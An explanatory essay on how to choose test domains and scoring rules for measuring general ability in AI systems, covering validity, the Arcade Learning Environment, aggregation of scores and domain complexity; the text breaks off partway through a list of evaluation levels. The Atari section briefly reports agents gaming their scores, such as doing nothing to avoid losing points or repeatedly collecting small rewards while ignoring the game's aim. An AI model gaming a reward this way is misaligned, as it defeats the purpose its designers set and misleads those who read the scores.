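# How to choose test domains for measuring general ability in AI systems

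## What a test domain is and where the criteria for choosing one come from

A test domain is an area of activity, such as programming contests or freelance design, from which researchers draw tasks to measure an AI system. The choice of domain matters most when a claim about the system's ability is broad. A hospital that wants to know whether a program can spot tumours on X-rays can test it on X-rays. But nobody can test a system on everything, so a claim that it is generally capable always rests on a sample of activities, and a different sample might have led to a different claim.

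A good test domain has the complexity of real activity. Its tasks are long and varied, information is incomplete, and much of the environment reacts to what the system does. It also has a measure of progress that different judges would score alike. Domains with both properties are hard to find. A multiple-choice quiz has a clear score but resembles very little of the work people do. Running a small company is real work, and experienced observers can disagree for years about whether someone did it well.

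### The vocabulary, by way of a driving test

In the British driving test, the domain is driving on public roads, and the task is one supervised drive along a route that the examiner picks from several set ones. The metric, the rule that turns a performance into a result, is a count of faults. According to the government's guidance page, *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a community of researchers has typically chosen it as their shared framework for comparison.

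A test also has a phenomenon it is meant to measure, which is easy to forget. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each one as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". For the driving test, the phenomenon is safe, competent driving. The score describes performance on the task, but the claim people care about is nearly always about the phenomenon.

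### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if the same candidate would get the same result again. In *Driving Tests* (2001), Baughan and Sexton had 366 learners take the driving test twice within a few days, and only 64% got the same result both times. That is not much better than the roughly 52% expected by chance at the study's pass rates. The examiners probably did not cause the inconsistency, because pairs of examiners in the same car agreed closely. The better explanation is that many learners book the test when they are only just good enough. If a learner averages one serious fault per drive, a drive without one is a matter of luck, and under a simple random model two tests agree only 53% of the time. A longer test would help because it gives the examiner more to count, and lengthening the test also works for an AI system whose results vary from run to run.

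Validity concerns which conclusions a test score supports. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes the main kinds of validity from psychological testing. Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure, so a driving test that never left the car park would lack it. Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that people already trust, as when a short mock test sorts learners the same way as the official test. Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity that concerns whether the score predicts something that matters later.

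The driving test does poorly on that last point. Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported in their first six months. The number of faults had no relation to the number of accidents among men and a weak one among women. Drivers with many faults did look less safe once the researchers adjusted for age, mileage and night driving, but they also drove less, which had hidden the difference. Everyone in the sample had passed, so the study cannot show how often the people who failed would have crashed.

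A construct is something abstract, such as an ability, that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert takes much more evidence than concluding that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. General ability is also a construct, and a very abstract one. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

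*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that no benchmark defined by a dataset can adequately capture general-purpose ability, and contrasts benchmarks meant to do so with older, narrower ones for practical tasks such as machine translation. This objection is strong against a single dataset presented as a test of general ability, but it seems weaker against a deliberate sample of many domains, as long as any claim about ability covers only the domains sampled.

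### Standards from outside and tests that researchers make

An externally validated standard is a measure of good performance that people outside the research team created and already rely on for their own purposes. For example, the British state uses the driving test to decide who may drive alone. (External validity is a separate concept that concerns whether a result carries over to other settings. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* reports that new methods often disappoint on datasets much like the ones in their own papers.) In a researcher-designed test, researchers make the tasks and set the pass mark in order to measure AI systems. One example in the review by Bean and colleagues has a model read invented conversations and answer questions about what each speaker believes. An outside standard makes it harder for researchers to shape a test around their own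 method, but it can mislead because it was built for people. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers. For such reasons the reviewers prefer newly built datasets to reused ones. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 43.3% included items that researchers wrote by hand, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

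### The Arcade Learning Environment

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues gave an early and unusually explicit list of criteria for choosing a domain. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and wanted to evaluate "general competency", meaning doing well at many tasks without being tailored to each. They considered a small set of adjustable toy problems a flawed test by definition, because designers end up fitting the method to the problems and the scores don't reflect how much expert work it would take to apply the method elsewhere. They wanted domains that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent what a system might face in practice, and created by an independent party to avoid experimenter's bias.

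Independence matters because even honest researchers can bias a test. People who invent a method and then a test for it tend to think of tests that resemble the problems they already had in mind. Bellemare and colleagues saw this in the field's own competitions, where the research community supplied most of the domains. Two stock problems kept recurring, and programs often received summaries, such as the exact location of each robot, so they did not have to interpret raw images. Competitions can therefore lack independence too.

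Test domains built by people outside AI research can include difficulties that researchers would leave out. The Atari version of Pong is an example. In research versions, the ball and paddle obey simple mechanics and a game lasts 200 to 1,000 time steps. An Atari game can easily last 10,000, and its paddle responds so oddly that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. No researcher would have designed the paddle that way, but real equipment is full of such quirks.

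The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, on an emulator (software that imitates the machine). The program being tested receives the screen image and responds with one of 18 joystick actions. The metric is the game's own score, so the game's makers had already decided what counted as doing well. The reward at each step is normally the change in score.

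Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For the final test, they started with the 381 games then listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode, ran on the emulator and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed, and drew 50 of those at random. The Wikipedia list was their sampling frame, much as a register of occupations is for later tests of paid work such as GDPval.

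The programs still learned each of the 50 games by playing it for 5,000 rounds, but the method's settings and its way of reading the screen stayed fixed. "Unseen" means that the designers had not adjusted the method with that game in mind.

Separating the tuning games from the test games revealed a weakness in DISCO, one of the five learning methods. DISCO was designed to find the moving objects on the screen, sort them into types and learn from their positions and speeds. On the tuning games, it reached between 61% and 96% of the best method's score. On six of the test games, it scored zero while the other four methods all scored points. The table compares three of the tuning games with three of those six test games.

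| Game | Role | DISCO | Best of the other four methods | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | tuning | 755 | 987 | 288 |
| Seaquest | tuning | 422 | 665 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | tuning | 239 | 250 | 156 |
| Battle Zone | test | 0 | 15,820 | 2,920 |
| River Raid | test | 0 | 1,904 | 1,609 |
| Time Pilot | test | 0 | 3,741 | 3,459 |

These are among DISCO's worst cases, and it did better on other games. But across the whole set, BASS, a cruder method that mostly recorded which colours appeared where, did significantly better than DISCO on 48 games and worse on five. Someone who saw only the results on the five tuning games would have judged DISCO a somewhat weaker method and missed how often it failed.

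### What the design left open

Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari games partly because they are simple. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, and they hoped researchers could meet the challenge fairly soon and then move on to newer machines. The fifty-five games are varied for video games, but all of them involve a joystick, a small screen and a running score, so in the broader sense of "domain", Atari is closer to one domain than to fifty-five.

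The games also lack chance, which nearly every real activity has. On the original ALE, the same sequence of actions almost always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that ignored the screen and replayed the best sequence of moves it had found. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the program had chosen. The Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while that of DQN, a neural network that uses the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

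An objective score can also reward the wrong thing. In the 2012 learning experiments, the best result in Tennis and Double Dunk came from a program that did nothing and so never lost a point. Machado and colleagues add that some programs score by collecting the same small rewards repeatedly while ignoring what a human player would see as the aim of the game. They also found that researchers had applied the split between tuning and test games inconsistently, which the independence of the game makers could not prevent. Some researchers tuned on the whole set, and others tuned separately for each game.

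Later designers have found full independence hard to keep. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) wanted games "designed by humans for humans" and started from popular titles on Apple's App Store and Steam. Copyright and incompatible software were obstacles to using the originals, so a language model rebuilt 100 of them as browser games, to a specification that required keyboard controls and a score. The ideas still came from outsiders, but the scoring no longer had to.

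The human comparison in the 2012 paper comes from one beginner who had never played an Atari game, and it gives the average of five rounds for selected games only. In Seaquest the beginner scored 156, and a program that pressed the same button throughout scored 160. Bellemare and colleagues were fair in offering the figures as a rough guide without claiming they were accurate, but "better than the human" means little with such a weak baseline. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 players, but small human samples are still used. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes GameWorld, a benchmark of 34 games whose human reference consists of one novice and one expert.

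The scores from 2012 are out of date. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DQN reached human level on six games in 2013, and a system published in 2020 succeeded on 57. A few games stayed hard for many methods. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares five learning programs, none of which scored above zero on Pitfall, where the human reference score is 6,464.

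Researchers now use the same games for other purposes. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models that take in both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They picked 20 games by hand, all of which depend on seeing motion, so a score supports a claim about following fast movement and acting on it, but little else. On 16 of the games they also ran programs trained only on that game, and these specialists came first on 14. ALE had always allowed such specialists. It tested the generality of the learning method, which could start afresh on every game, and never required a single trained program to play them all.

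## Stating what the score is meant to show

Bellemare and colleagues wrote down what they meant by "general competency" before they picked the games, so they knew which kind of generality they wanted to measure. Anyone who tests a newer system for general ability should also define the term first, rather than collect whatever tests are at hand and then describe the result in the broadest words that seem to fit.

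### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues turn this advice into a procedure. The evaluator decides whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, then states the claim explicitly and checks whether the evidence supports it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), gives two examples. "Model A can be used as a calculator" is a claim about arithmetic accuracy, and high marks on standardised maths tests are fair evidence for it. "Model A is intelligent" is a claim about a construct, and a high score on Olympiad problems does little to support it.

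A wider claim needs more evidence, and different kinds of it. Suppose a system does well on a set of physics questions. To claim that it can answer physics questions, the evaluator has to show that the set covers the subject and that the result holds in other settings. To claim that it would pass a PhD qualifying exam, the evaluator also needs evidence that the score predicts marks on that exam. To claim that it can reason scientifically, the evaluator needs further evidence that the parts of the test relate to each other as a theory of reasoning predicts, and that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not merely reflect memorised facts. The evaluator should also consider what happens when people act on the score, which is called consequential validity.

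The brief applies this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a system can answer questions of this type in these three sciences. Claiming that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, such as results on open-ended questions and in subjects like medicine and engineering. The claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, since GPQA contains no logic puzzles or philosophical arguments, and nobody had shown that its scores track results in real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues say these ratings are subjective. They also allow people to run the procedure backwards, from an existing score to the broadest claim it supports, which is useful because most people who rely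 on a benchmark did not build it.

### Making "this system is generally capable" testable

The claim that a score shows general capability needs the most evidence, because general capability is a construct. The claim is also too vague to test as it stands. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that even a more precise phrase, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the comparison allows.

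Aguilera Briones then used rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological tests, the ability to learn new skills, and a scale of capability levels. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the comparison, so the individual results deserve limited weight. But it is easy to accept the broader point that people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is general.

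Here is one way to fill the gaps:

*In at least 45 of 50 fields of desk work, including ten for which its developers did not prepare it, this system, working alone with ordinary office software, produces work at least as good as the median practitioner's.*

Each part of this sentence constrains the choice of domains. "Desk work" rules out Atari and driving. The fifty fields have to be drawn from a source such as a register of occupations. The ten unprepared fields have to stay secret, or at least be new to the developers. "Median practitioner" requires a comparison with people who work in each field, because "human" alone is too vague. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human level" to be a well-defined reference point.

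The evaluator can now ask whether the fifty fields cover desk work reasonably well, and whether the results would hold with real clients, who change their minds and forget to mention things. No trusted measure of general capability exists to compare the score with, so the evaluator has to rely on narrower checks, such as whether results in some fields predict results in others. An employer who reads only the words "generally capable" might also use the system in one of the five fields where it failed. If the evidence for the broad claim is weak, the evaluator can still report how the system did in the fifty fields.

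### Five readings of generality

The "45 of 50" in that claim is a rule for combining scores, and the choice of rule can decide which system looks more general. Suppose two systems take tests in four domains, each marked from 0 to 100. System A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10, while System B scores 65 in all four.

| Reading of generality | System A | System B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70 | 65 | A |
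| Weighted mean (fourth domain 40%, the others 20% each) | 58 | 65 | B |
| Lowest score | 10 | 65 | B |
| Share of domains at 50 or above | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | B |
| Share of domains at 70 or above | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | A |
| Score on the unprepared domain, if that is the fourth | 10 | 65 | B |
| Score on the unprepared domain, if that is the first | 90 | 65 | A |

**Mean score.** The mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. It also depends on how the evaluator divides activities into domains. If the evaluator splits the fourth domain into three smaller ones and A scores 10 in each, A's mean drops to 50, below B's, although neither system has changed. A mean makes sense only if the number of domains of each kind reflects how much that kind of activity matters.

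Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the best-known recent example of using a mean in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They score ten abilities, each worth 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 (2025) got 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

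A weighted mean makes explicit how important the evaluator considers each domain. In the example, if the first three domains have equal weights, A stays ahead as long as the fourth carries less than 31.25% of the total. The evaluator then has to defend the weights, perhaps with figures for how many hours people spend on each activity. Leaving a domain out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) uses the same theory of human abilities but weights them by how central they are. One stated limitation is that a system could score 95% and still lack motor control or the ability to navigate.

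Using the lowest score takes generality to mean having no serious gaps. One practical argument for this is that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is unreliable, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

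The drawback of using the lowest score is that it depends on one domain, so a faulty test in that domain would determine the result. Adding domains can lower the score but never raise it, so broad evaluations will tend to produce lower scores than narrow ones. An evaluator who uses the lowest score should include only domains in which a system must be competent to count as general.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the mean and the lowest score with a single formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen number p,

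M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. It equals the geometric mean at p = 0 (taken as a limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. System A gets 70 at p = 1, 52 at p = 0 and 30 at p = −1, and approaches 10 in the limit. System B gets 65 at every p because its scores are all equal, and it overtakes A once p drops below about 0.65.

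Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1, which would give A about 51. The same calculation lowers GPT-5's score from a listed mean of 58 to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. That choice has a large effect, since GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 in Fourati's results but would be about 39 if zeros were replaced with 1%. Fourati also finds it encouraging that 24 is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This seems like weak support, because percentages from different tests don't share a unit.

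**Share of domains above a threshold.** The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff made that point about units in 2012, in a passage that *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* quotes. Accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. The average of the two accuracies isn't useful. Counting the domains above a threshold avoids this problem because each domain can have its own pass mark.

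The result then depends heavily on the pass marks. If the same mark applies throughout, B does better when it is above 10 and up to 65, and A does better when it is above 65 and up to 90. Evaluators should set the marks before testing and prefer domains where outsiders have already set a pass mark, as in the driving test.

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework *Levels of AGI* takes this approach. As Todd summarises it in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats the 50th percentile of skilled humans and an "expert" one the 90th, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that the tasks should have real-world social, economic or artistic value. "A wide range" doesn't specify what share of domains a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), includes a stricter profile, in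 which a system scores above the median of a human sample on all ten of the mental faculties it lists. Requiring a pass on every faculty is a version of the lowest-score reading and is just as sensitive to one bad test.

**Score on domains the developers did not prepare for.** François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument. On this view, A's four scores mean little unless we know how A got them. If its developers trained it hard on the first three domains, the 10 is the only informative number. If the first domain was new to it, the 90 there is impressive. The evaluator needs domains that the developers did not know about, and must find out what the system trained on. That is difficult with general-purpose models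 because they learn from enormous collections of text.

No formula can settle which reading is right, because every formula assumes something about how ability works. Jo and Wilson (2026) make this argument about benchmark scores generally in *Position*. A plain average assumes that all questions are equally informative. Item response theory, which many school tests use, accounts for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so it can rate two models differently even when they got the same number of questions right. Other statistical models from education link each question to a set of skills, and they differ on whether a student needs all of those skills or just one.

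If most real tasks draw on all four domains at once, A will keep failing, and the lowest score is the better guide. If most tasks need only one domain, A will usually be more useful than B. A separate pass mark for each domain, with some domains held back from the developers, seems the most defensible rule for what people ordinarily mean by "generally capable". Publishing every domain score as well takes little extra effort and lets readers who disagree apply their own rule.

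### The objection that no dataset can stand for general ability

All five readings assume that the domains are worth combining. Raji, Bender and colleagues doubt this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

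They see the same problem in two influential benchmarks. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was meant to cover the whole world of objects. Its categories came from WordNet, an English word hierarchy that linguists had built for other purposes, and 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India. For GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", the creators collected 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The tasks they kept all involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. Doing well on GLUE shows that a system can handle those tasks, yet in 2021 Microsoft described a model's result on the successor benchmark, SuperGLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

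Raji and colleagues think that making such benchmarks bigger would still not make them cover everything. They want benchmarks to go back to concrete tasks with a clear context of use. To investigate broader abilities, they suggest other methods, including systematically built test items, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and close analysis of its errors.

The replies answer some of the complaints in this objection better than others. One complaint is that benchmark makers choose tasks arbitrarily. Raji and colleagues say that the tasks in a legitimate test of general ability would be chosen systematically or with reference to a theory of the abilities involved. The recent ability lists are attempts to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the theory behind most modern IQ tests. Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience to list eight basic faculties, such as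 attention, memory and reasoning, and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition.

Another complaint is that any dataset is finite. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by specifying tasks and leaving the dataset open. They describe an ability, give sample questions ("Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread?") and let people grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Passing a particular dataset is usually necessary but never sufficient. This makes the definition harder to game but less objective, since two people can reach different totals for the same system. Burnell and colleagues keep fixed tests but want them private, audited by a third party, and varied in format within each faculty. They found large gaps in the existing tests for several faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

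The complaint about practical context is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks, and that anyone deploying a system also needs to test it on the actual work. So an employer could not learn much from a high score on either list about how a system would handle the company's accounts.

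The two lists, each with ten entries, also disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed and hearing a tenth of the total each, while Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from their ten faculties and treat hearing as one part of perception. A list of human abilities also may not be the right way to divide up a machine's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe systems that use a very long working memory to make up for their inability to store anything permanently. Jo and Wilson note that AI models, unlike people, often fail systematically when a question is rephrased, whereas the standard theories of human testing treat such failures as random noise.

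Salaudeen and colleagues favour the more modest reply of limiting the claim to the domains sampled. Whether a score can support a broader claim depends on how strongly abilities correlate in machines. In people, someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. If machine abilities correlate in the same way, a short list of abilities could predict a great deal. If they don't, sampling real activities is safer, because it does not rely on a theory of the abilities behind them.

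### How often benchmark makers support their claims

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how common these problems are in published work. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. To check the reviewers' consistency, a second person coded 46 of the papers again. Agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are somewhat rough.

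Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

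Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The others give readers no statistical basis for judging whether a small lead is more than luck. This matters for every interpretation of generality, especially those that use a pass mark, because one point can turn a fail into a pass.

Convenience sampling means using whatever data is easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% relied on it in part. These add up to 39.3%, but elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the overall figure, so the true total is unclear. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Raji and colleagues complained about convenience sampling in GLUE in 2021, and the practice has evidently continued.

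Benchmark developers can state clearly what a score is meant to show and still do careless work later. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) treats clarity about purpose and scope as part of a good benchmark. Its reviewers scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most did best at the design stage and worst at implementation, which includes basics such as whether outsiders can get the scoring script. Neither review covers every benchmark. Bean and colleagues looked only at conference papers on text and images, so their figures may not hold for benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

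## Judging whether a domain has real complexity

A claim about fifty fields of desk work needs test domains that are about as complex as desk work. Hard domains are easy to mistake for complex ones. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers mentally is too hard for nearly everyone, but it involves only one kind of object, a few rules and no surprises. Most people can organise a leaving party for a colleague, even though it involves a budget, a guest list, people who don't reply and a room that someone else has already booked.

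### Complexity and difficulty

Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, use "complexity" for the space of possibilities in a domain and "difficulty" for the challenge that a particular new situation in that space poses. They compare chess with a self-driving car. The car may encounter thousands of kinds of object and many other road users, while chess has very few kinds of object and only one opponent. But if the car only has to move forward one yard and has a command for exactly that, its task is trivial, and beating a strong chess player takes far more computation and strategy.

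A rich setting does not guarantee a complex task, so an evaluator who picks "driving" or "accounting" as a domain still has to check how much of it the test tasks use. Extra detail can even make a task simpler. In another of Doctor and colleagues' examples, a boulder adds a new kind of object to a maze but leaves less to search if it blocks a wrong turn.

### What chess did and did not show

Chess is a useful test domain because the winner of a game is clear, players had a rating system long before AI researchers needed one, and people take years to become strong. It is complex in its number of legal positions, usually estimated at around 10⁴⁴, but otherwise simple. All those positions come from 64 squares and six kinds of piece, both players see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and nothing outside the game can affect it.

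In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. It examined around 200 million positions a second on hardware built for chess, and it could do nothing else. Its win showed that a machine could play chess at the highest level without the many other abilities that strong human players have, which had led people to see chess as a sign of general intelligence.

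In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that one learning method, starting from the rules alone, could become stronger than the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Only the method was general, because a separate network was trained for each game, as in the Arcade Learning Environment. All three games are closed and fully visible, and a computer can simulate them perfectly, millions of times. The results are therefore good evidence about games of this kind, but little evidence about activities in which nobody has written down the rules or a failed attempt costs money.

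Doctor and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a system leaves a closed setting. Engineers had built an underwater robot's planning software in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant that something in the world had changed. In the sea, many different readings can mean the same thing, so the software would keep finding discrepancies and making new plans, and the robot could freeze or drift off course. The engineers fixed this by grouping similar readings before the planner saw them. Without the fix, the robot could not have completed any worthwhile task, so good results in the simulator were little evidence of how the software would perform in the sea.

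### A checklist for complexity

A single impressive number, such as the count of possible chess positions, is a poor guide to a domain's complexity, so it is better to look at several features separately. The table compares chess on six features with CEO-Bench, a Princeton benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) runs a simulated software company. The details of CEO-Bench come from The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

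| Feature | A way to measure it | Chess | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Median time that several experienced people take | A few hours per game | 500 simulated days |
| States and actions | Count the kinds of object and the options at a typical step | 6 kinds of piece, about 35 legal moves | 34 tools, 19 database tables, 26 customer segments |
| Missing information | Count the facts that a practitioner needs but has to ask for, look up or infer | Only the opponent's intentions | Customers' satisfaction and willingness to pay |
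| Interaction with people | Count the exchanges in which someone's reply changes the next step | One opponent, who replies only with moves | Negotiations with simulated clients |
| Unexpected events | Have practitioners write a plan first, then count how often they depart from it | None outside the rules | Competitors raise customers' expectations, and preferences shift |
| Inputs and outputs | Count the formats that come in and the formats that the result requires | A position in, a move out | Records, complaints and news in; code, prices and posts out |

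Length is the easiest feature to measure, and benchmarks of paid work such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already report expert hours. The timing should come from people who know the work, because newcomers take longer for reasons unrelated to the task. Length alone is weak evidence of complexity, since a simple task like copying a thousand addresses into a spreadsheet can take all day.

States and actions are harder to count outside games, since nobody can list every state of a real company. One substitute is to watch ten practitioners do the same kind of job, list every tool and type of step each one uses, and count how many new entries the tenth adds. If the list is still growing quickly, a few test tasks will miss much of the domain.

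The rows should stay separate. Adding them up would hide the difference between chess, which is extreme on one row, and work that is moderately complex on all six.

A checklist like this is useful only if different people fill it in the same way. In a chapter for the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo tested something similar by defining 18 features of AI tests and having students in AI-related subjects rate 36 benchmarks, competitions and datasets on them. The raters agreed consistently on whether a test was isolated from outside influences and moderately well on how realistic it was, but they often disagreed on whether it covered a representative range of what it was meant to measure. Features that a rater can observe or count are therefore safer to include than overall judgements of quality.

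By their ratings, about 80% of the tests had realistic content, but few took place in real life, and nearly all were fully isolated from the outside world. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo call that isolation desirable because outside events can spoil a comparison, but they also recommend more testing in real-world settings, which can't be fully isolated.

### Attempts to measure complexity with a formula

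A common scale for complexity would let evaluators compare chess with accountancy directly. Doctor and colleagues sketch one way to build it. They represent a domain as a network whose points are possible states of the world and whose lines are actions that lead from one state to another. They then look at how many states and actions there are, how rare the successful paths are, and how much the states and actions differ from each other. A network in which one wrong step makes the goal unreachable is more complex than one of the same size with many routes to the goal.

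Some of a domain's complexity depends on the system acting in it. A large rock matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but hardly at all to a robot bulldozer. For this reason, Doctor and colleagues separate the complexity of the domain itself from the part that depends on the system's goals, plans and skills. They offer a framework but do not calculate the complexity of any real activity. They also leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder, and how to compare domains with infinitely many states.

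Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, do produce numbers. They describe three ways of looking at complexity and illustrate each with chess. It could mean the practice games and theory needed to master chess, the time and energy a player uses, or the pieces and rules that make up the game. They choose the view based on resources, and treat a domain as complex if only a large program can do well in it. In simplified notation,

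C = ∫ L(v) dv, from the lowest possible score to the highest,

where L(v) is the size of the smallest program that can reach score v. Suppose a domain has scores from 0 to 100. If a program of size 10 can reach any score up to 50, and higher scores need a program of size 1,000, then C is 50 × 10 + 50 × 1,000, or 50,500. If size 10 is enough for every score, C is only 1,000.

Nobody can find the smallest possible program for most domains, so Pereyda and Holder approximate it. They train many neural networks of different sizes for the same length of time, fit a line relating size to score, and use the area under the line as their estimate. They tested this on four image datasets and on Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The estimate was highest for an image dataset with 100 categories and lowest for Cartpole. This ranking matched what they expected, and the values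 were close to those from a standard measure of information content.

The trials did not compare domains as different as chess and accountancy. The values are also relative, because Pereyda and Holder scale them to add up to 1 across the domains being compared, so adding a domain changes all of them. Cartpole was the only interactive domain, and they removed the interaction for the main comparison by turning it into a labelling exercise. Missing information, other people and surprises played almost no part in the trials. The formula also counts whatever is hard for a neural network as complex, which blurs the distinction that Doctor and colleagues drew. For now, the checklist is more useful for choosing domains.

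### From question-answering to open-world evaluation

Even a complex domain can produce a simple test if the evaluator trims the tasks to make them easy to score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, arrange testing methods on a spectrum with five levels. An essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, gives examples of each:

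1. Single questions with checkable answers, such as GPQA.
2. Open-ended chat, in which the system writes a free reply to a request.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench, where an agent fixes faults in real software and automatic tests check the result.
4. Agent benchmarks in which researchers also study the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did.
5. Open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people examine what happened in detail.

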